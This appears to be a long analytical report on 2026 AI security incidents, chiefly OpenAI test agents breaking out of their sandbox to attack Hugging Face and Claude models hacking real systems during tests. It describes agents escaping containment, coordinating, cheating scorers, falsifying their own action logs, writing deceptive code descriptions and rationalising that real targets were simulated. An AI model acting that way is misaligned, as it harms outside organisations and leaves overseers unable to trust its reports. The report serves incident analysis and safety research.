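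Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

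The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this kind of work every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic hasn't said how many more requests the classifier blocks, so we can't easily tell how much defenders lost. But if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, blocking it can't have prevented much harm, and the main benefit of the change was to get the model back on sale.

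Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos. When it upgraded both in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, these are also the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

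## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a month after researchers jailbroke Fable 5 without attacking anyone, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the models to attack the site, and they didn't need a jailbreak because OpenAI had switched off many of their safeguards for the test.

This was accidental overreach on a very large scale, and it is unusually well documented. Hugging Face had logs from its own machines, OpenAI had the agents' commands and chains of thought, and outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI analysing them. Their accounts agree on most of what happened but differ somewhat on why it happened.

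### ExploitGym and the shared package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a particular flaw, and the agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting that flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions made this clear and warned agents that other approaches would fail. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

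Many of the tasks were impossible. It is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit a given flaw, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. For 198 of the tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever found a solution.

OpenAI switched its classifiers off, as is common in such tests. According to its technical report, the agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its products use. Under these conditions, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

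Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, so OpenAI let them use a package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and stored them. The server was connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so an agent that could control it could reach the internet. Thousands of agents shared the server, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

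### Warning signs from May to July

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get them through the package server, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file, guessed that a different agent might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

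By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly using information from the board. An internal team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. But the leaders who dealt with the problem in July still didn't know the board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They also saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop.

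The agents' heavy use brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI then found the unauthorised administrator account, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. It also built a new server, which erased the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Staff could easily have misjudged these signs, since suspicious network activity is normal during a hacking test. But OpenAI had already seen agents leave their sandboxes by late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

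### The break-in

Agents reached the internet through the new server early on 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting on the new board. The attack then developed in stages:

- On 9 July, agents took over an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud-computing service. This gave them a base outside OpenAI.
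- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. It shared them on the board.
- On the morning of 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of their own credentials. That afternoon, agents began running commands on those servers.
- On 12 July, agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging.
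- On 13 July, agents downloaded private source code, and Hugging Face shut them out.

The agents ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that prepare datasets for Hugging Face's users) and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also drafted a change to the company's private code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test that Anthropic had used on Mythos Preview.

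The agents might have got further if they had all kept running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of those on the board stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some outside process probably ended the runs. So the attack was already fading when Hugging Face stopped it.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company didn't know whose agents they were. It suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it reported the break-in to the police. It didn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model.

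Hugging Face's assumption was reasonable, because most of what it saw would also fit a deliberate attack:

| What happened at Hugging Face | What it could suggest | What the agents' records later showed |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used other people's credentials | A thief had stolen or bought them | An agent found them in a public dataset |
| Thousands of actions came from many short-lived sandboxes | One attacker ran a large automated system | Hundreds of agents in separate test runs had found each other |
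| The intruder collected passwords and source code | A spy or criminal planned to use them later | Most agents hoped to learn something that would help them cheat on a test |
| A malicious code change had a harmless description | A person was hiding the attack | An agent wrote the misleading description |

As in the 2025 espionage campaign, the victim's logs recorded what the intruder did but gave very little evidence of whether a person intended it. The choice of customer datasets suggested that no one did, because most criminals would have little use for material about hacking tests. But a rival developer might well want to steal test answers, so a deliberate attack was still possible.

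Schneier points out that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A government with only Hugging Face's logs could easily have mistaken such an accident for espionage.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack, since people would have needed days to read more than 17,000 logged events. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't detect that the requests came from a victim.

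Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which finished the analysis within hours. The company ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials and the attacker's data stayed inside the company. It now advises other organisations to choose and prepare a model of this kind before they need it.

This incident is a real example of the trade-off that critics of Fable 5's classifiers complained about. Hugging Face had to get past classifiers, while the agents attacking it did not. It shows that a defender may need special access on the day of an attack, when there is no time to apply for it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders afterwards. The incident doesn't show that the classifiers did more harm than good, because the attack came from a test in which OpenAI had removed them, and Hugging Face soon found an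 alternative.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The company still didn't know that its own models were responsible.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the package server. The activity came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI found an outside storage account that agents had been using, containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was behind the attack.

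Hugging Face had found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the network name of OpenAI's package server. The name was a good lead but didn't prove by itself that the attack came from OpenAI, because an outside attacker could have hijacked the server and used it as a relay. The match between the credentials, the storage account and the server was much stronger evidence. OpenAI was partly lucky to find the match so soon. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July to start the search.

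These records established whose agents had carried out the attack. The companies also needed records of what the agents were working on to show that no person had intended it. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked application on Modal, and these contained answers submitted to a test as well as attack commands. OpenAI had the original tasks and the chains of thought, which showed that agents with an ExploitGym task had decided to attack Hugging Face as a way to cheat.

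OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, but outsiders waited more than a month for most of the evidence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on the company to explain what happened. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also asked for $100 million worth of computing to build defences. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission second. He had a point, since the announcement stressed the models' capability, which is also what OpenAI sells. But later reports mostly support its claims about that capability, and they make OpenAI look considerably worse.

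### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, counting those that only helped, for example by searching the web for credentials.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 that joined the attack were no more than 3.5% of the total. Most agents never found the board. Of the 1,200 that did, about 58% joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some only briefly.

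Many recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they know that such recognition was common but not how many of the 700 showed it.

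Occasionally, agents that recognised the limit acted on it. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person), even though the agents were proposing to send it from a machine they had hacked.

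More often, the agents overrode their doubts. One paused after writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, which may explain why they gave so much weight to an unfamiliar agent's message. At best, this partly excuses the agent, because it had correctly identified what its user had authorised, and a message from another agent in the same position couldn't change that.

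A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some saw no way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their job.

### Answers or the scorer

The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face's timeline gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program would mark their answers.

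The investigators make a good argument that the agents didn't need to steal flags from Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. No honest answer could pass that check on an impossible task, so they looked for a way to fool it.

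Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to get around such a check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

The figures on motive are less decisive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and signs of how the scorer had treated it.

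OpenAI's August account describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. That seems about right, though the scorer was probably the more important motive by the time of the attack. The difference matters for prevention because an agent that is only looking for an answer should stop once it has one, and these agents kept going for days after they had the answers.

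Several agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One agent hesitated to give up its large remaining budget, then decided under pressure from other agents that the sacrifice was "rational". The attack began as an attempt to cheat on a test, but by this point many agents were working for the group.

None of the explanations for the break-in involves a person who wanted it or any wish to harm Hugging Face. How this affects legal liability is a separate question, and Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

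### What the investigators could check

OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, then for four more when they found gaps in the data. On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 to agents in the set. Their main counts are therefore fairly reliable, although a report written after the first visit would have missed a great deal.

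The investigators covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. Their scope excluded OpenAI's training of the models, the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and any attacks on other companies unless those attacks helped the agents reach Hugging Face. Readers must rely on OpenAI's account for all of these. The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident.

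The investigators also couldn't read most of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, which took roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to point out that an agent's disguised code change was malicious. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

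OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, but the investigators state that any important removal is noted in it. They also admit that they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. These pressures seem unlikely to have changed the main findings, since much of the report embarrasses OpenAI.

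In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, so a logged command and result don't prove that the agent ran that command or got that result.

The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A skilful falsification would be hard to find, which is also what would make it useful. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with its own independent records, so an agent that edited one set would have had to edit the other to match.

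### A leaky sandbox or misaligned agents

One explanation of the incident is that OpenAI failed to contain its agents. It connected the sandboxes to a server with internet access, let thousands of agents share it, and restarted the tests after agents had already taken over the server once. OpenAI has a partial excuse, because the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's next release listed eight vulnerabilities credited to the work with OpenAI. But a developer that tests whether models can find unknown flaws should expect them to find some in the test's own software.

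The other explanation is that the agents were misaligned, meaning that they knowingly acted against what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI identifies four contributing patterns: cheating to earn reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It found that training had encouraged some of these patterns. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. During one of its training runs, the research model tried to probe the surrounding systems increasingly often.

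Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have looked for other gaps. They also attacked OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster there. An agent that stayed within the limits of its task could have worked safely in the same leaky sandbox, as the few that refused to join did.

OpenAI's experiments after the incident suggest that the behaviour depends a great deal on the setting. When it repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software from its products, the agents' propensity to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. This is encouraging for customers, but it wouldn't necessarily be enough for a test of this size. A hundredfold drop from 700 agents would still leave seven, and one was enough to find the credentials. (Seven agents might never have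 formed a group, so the real reduction in risk could be larger.)

OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its monitors with hindsight, using the behaviour they now detect. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

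In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader replies that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This fairly describes how the attack began, but it doesn't make the agents less misaligned, since many recognised the limit and crossed it anyway. It also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own tasks for the group.

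Both explanations are correct, because the attack required both failures. Containment was easier to fix, and fixing it alone would have protected Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour is more worrying in the long run, because the same models are also used where a sandbox isn't practical. OpenAI has responded to both failures by isolating its tests more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken. It also shut down the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold.

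### The same access in an attacker's hands

The break-in is better evidence of what models could do if misused than a score on a simulated network, because Hugging Face's systems were real and had people defending them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and went from running their first command on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They were looking for something of no value to anyone else, but an attacker with the same access could have sold the credentials or tampered with models that other people download. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

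Ordinary customers couldn't have done the same with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI sells, at least without a jailbreak, because its classifiers would have flagged the requests. Someone who stole a model's weights wouldn't face those classifiers but would still need a great deal of computing power, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like this in the near future, and says other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be as capable.

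It is less clear how much the agents discovered for themselves. The forum post *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* reports that a human security researcher had been publicly experimenting on Hugging Face with one of the techniques the agents used. The agents may have learned it from those experiments, though the post's analysts can't say how likely that is. If they did, their success depended partly on what they could look up during the attack, and filtering the scraped training data wouldn't have stopped them from learning the technique.

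## Anthropic's four test incidents and the experiments on motive

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Three days later it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, these attacks were accidental overreach. Anthropic then reran parts of three incidents with altered evidence to test whether the models had identified their targets as real and whether doing so would have stopped the attacks.

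### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, which turned up in a search of 141,006 test runs. The fourth appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. By then the company had searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

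In every case the model was working on a capture-the-flag task built by Irregular, an outside supplier of such tests. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines did have access, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. The prompts didn't list which systems were in scope. The models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

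| Model | What it did to real systems | What it took them for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Parts of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company's web application and copied user records | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into one company's systems | Targets in a sealed copy of the internet |
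| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Machines set up for the exercise |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, because it expected the fictional company in its task to install the package. It spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. The account required an email address, and at one point Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

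Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then acknowledged that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but decided that it was probably in a simulation. It gave two reasons. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the date on the systems was in 2026. The certificates were genuine, and it was 2026. (A model's training data stops some time before its release, so the correct date can look like an invented future one.)

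Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In its chain of thought, the model plainly described a real website with real users, but it assumed the company was in scope because the name matched and it could reach the site. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model also deleted a user's account.

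The test system shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into a company's systems. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the target out of scope and stopped.

In January 2026, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, but between attempts it carried on and attacked an outsider. Anthropic has studied this incident in much less depth than the others, so the experiments described below concern the first three.

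### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been told to attack something and falsely assured that they were offline, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target didn't prove that anything was wrong. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

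That explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their situation. A month later, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company still blamed the set-up but added two failures of the models themselves. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness:

- Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying its actions.
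- Recklessness means that a model tends to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. (The law uses the word in its own sense.)

Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The new explanation adds to the old one. Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. But a false statement in the prompt can explain only why a model started out with the wrong idea, not why Mythos 5 kept that idea through more than 1,800 actions, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had correctly identified as real.

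The September account is also less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, which is a reason to take it seriously, but it is still a company's analysis of its own models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record for others to study, but not the remaining records. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

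METR, which had helped to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, agreed to examine all four incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to records and staff. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October, was a separate project. It was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

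### Comparing the model's words with its evidence

The simplest way to study a model's motives is to read its chain of thought, but models don't always write down everything that influences them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and a reader can't tell from those statements alone whether it had good reason to think so.

Anthropic therefore showed the outputs that the model's tools had returned during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw nothing else from the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs had probably come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%.

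These figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the original model volunteered its remarks. That difference can't explain much of the gap, because even among the actions where the model took a position, it labelled the evidence as real about 1.5% of the time (1.1 ÷ 73.1).

The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said that there was no internet access. A sensible reader of that prompt would discount the first few signs of a real system. But the signs should add up. Suppose the prompt justified putting the chance of a real internet at only 1%, and that each sign was four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. (Both numbers are invented.) The starting odds are then 1 to 99, and each independent sign multiplies them by four:

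- after one sign, the odds are 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%
- after four signs, the odds are 256 to 99, a chance of about 72%

The signs in the incident weren't fully independent, since anyone who could simulate one website convincingly could probably simulate several. Even so, the model encountered them over many hours, and it interpreted some of the clearest ones as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

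The research model showed a milder version of the same bias. Copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation pointed to a real system, while the model itself had labelled only 31% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it had run tests to find out whether the system was real, and some of the evidence it saw was misleading, such as implausibly fast replies. The original mistake wasn't a fluke, since the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time when Anthropic replayed the deliberation.

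### Asking the model

Anthropic also cut off the records at many points, inserted a question from a human and let the model answer. The answers depended a good deal on the question's wording. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model became less willing to admit the risk as evidence of it accumulated, which is hard to explain unless something else was shaping its answers.

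One such influence may be how the software shortens the record of a long run. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. The admissions fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. Some of what looks like a change of mind may therefore depend on which doubts were left in the summary.

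Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, with the rate rising from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. That is plausible, but an invitation to write privately might also encourage a model to speculate, and Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

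The answers were inconsistent even within a single conversation. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or cut back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% without any new evidence.

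Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This assumes that the model had the same settled belief both times. It may instead have worked out a new answer each time, influenced by what the question seemed to call for. The answers would then not be lies, but they would be poor evidence of what the model believed while it was acting.

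The admissions that Anthropic got from the other models have a similar problem. The research model always conceded, at least partly, that its reasoning had been biased. But Anthropic had already told it in the question that it was explaining away evidence, so agreeing may show little more than a willingness to accept criticism. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the real company's system, but it always backed down when asked next who had authorised it and whether this covered a real company's live system. So the model could work out the right answer when somebody raised the question, though it almost never raised the question itself during the attack.

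### Changing the evidence

Resampling avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic reran the model from a chosen point in the record, often with the evidence edited, and checked whether its actions changed. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, then stronger signs that the target is real should make it attack less.

Anthropic took the Mythos 5 record at action 67, where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, and edited the preceding output to make the systems look more clearly real, for instance by adding genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%.

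A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose the model attacked in half of the runs where it didn't mention that the target might be real, and in none of the runs where it did. The overall attack rate would then have been:

- with the original evidence: 0.89 × 50% ≈ 45%
- with the stronger evidence: 0.12 × 50% = 6%

The rate hardly changed, so writing down the doubt seems to have had little effect on what the model did. In one run, the model wrote that PyPI looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

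However, "might be real" is a weak statement, and the model may still have thought a simulation was much more likely. When Anthropic asked at the end of the rerun whether real people or systems might be affected, only 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% with the original evidence. These figures combine action 67 with an earlier point, and their margins of error overlap. Most of the doubts that the stronger evidence produced were therefore about the target rather than the people who might be harmed.

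When Anthropic added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model no longer published the package by its original route in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Looking for a legitimate target is harmless in itself. But the research model also looked for one when Anthropic gave it clear evidence that its surroundings were real, and in its original run a search for substitute targets had led it to attack a real company.

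The added line may have worked partly as an instruction. Real servers don't normally carry a line saying they aren't replicas, so the model could have read it as a warning from whoever ran the exercise. The drop to 0% shows that something could stop the model, but not how sure it had to be that the servers were real before it stopped.

Anthropic tested instructions directly by adding a message from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The closer this message was to the model's next action, the better it worked:

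| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of an explicit rule, and the same happened with the other two models. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. A rule at the start might well have worked better than these reminders, because the model would have read it before it began attacking anything. But it isn't safe to assume that a model will keep following a single sentence in a prompt for thirty hours.

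In all these experiments, another model usually had to invent the outside systems' responses, and it couldn't reproduce them perfectly. The reruns also started from records that were already full of hacking, and a model may continue in the style of what it has just read. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs, and people couldn't check them all. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions.

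### Different remedies for different models

The same kind of experiment gave quite different results for Opus 4.7. Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the company had existed for years. This made almost no difference, which is unsurprising, since the model already thought the company was real. It still interacted with the company's systems in about two thirds of runs. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and a firm message from the user reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have respected limits on its authority when it came across them, but it didn't look for them.

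The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after resampling. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, allowing up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in 5.5% of the replays. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping would be about 43% within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about 94% within 500. If the stretches weren't independent, because a model that has carried on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the July argument that newer models respond better relied on an unusual outcome.

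This model's behavior still depended on whether it believed the company was real. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when Anthropic wrote into its chain of thought that the company was real. On its own, it rarely became sure enough of this to back off.

Letting the research model quit was more effective than giving it better evidence. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from the point where its target had gone down, the model then gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times and found that the command was broken. A working way to quit might have prevented the attack in at least these two incidents, without any improvement in the models' reasoning.

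### Reading the model's internal activity

When a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, that influence what it writes next. Researchers try to read activations for information the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic used one tool that turns them into short English descriptions, and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

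The first tool detected a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had called it simulated. The second detected signs of uncertainty, such as activations typical of "probably" and "perhaps", slightly more often when the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%). The model expressed no such doubts in writing.

This could mean that Mythos 5 had suspicions it never expressed. But the tool that writes the descriptions can produce false ones, and the meaning of "real" in them is unclear. A description stating that a real payment page has loaded might only mean that the page works. Running the tool on a model in a genuine simulation would show how often it produces such descriptions by mistake.

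Anthropic also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in about 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. The company points out that the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic treats the results from both tools as weak support for its other findings, which seems right because they would not establish anything by themselves.

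### A sincere belief or an excuse

An ordinary mistake does not easily explain why Mythos 5 mostly failed to change course when the evidence improved, since copies of the same model could read that evidence correctly. The evidence also counts against the possibility that the model knew PyPI was real and wrote about a simulation as a cover story. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model never tried to conceal what it had done. A model that was only pretending would also have had no obvious reason to stop when a line of output showed that the host was real.

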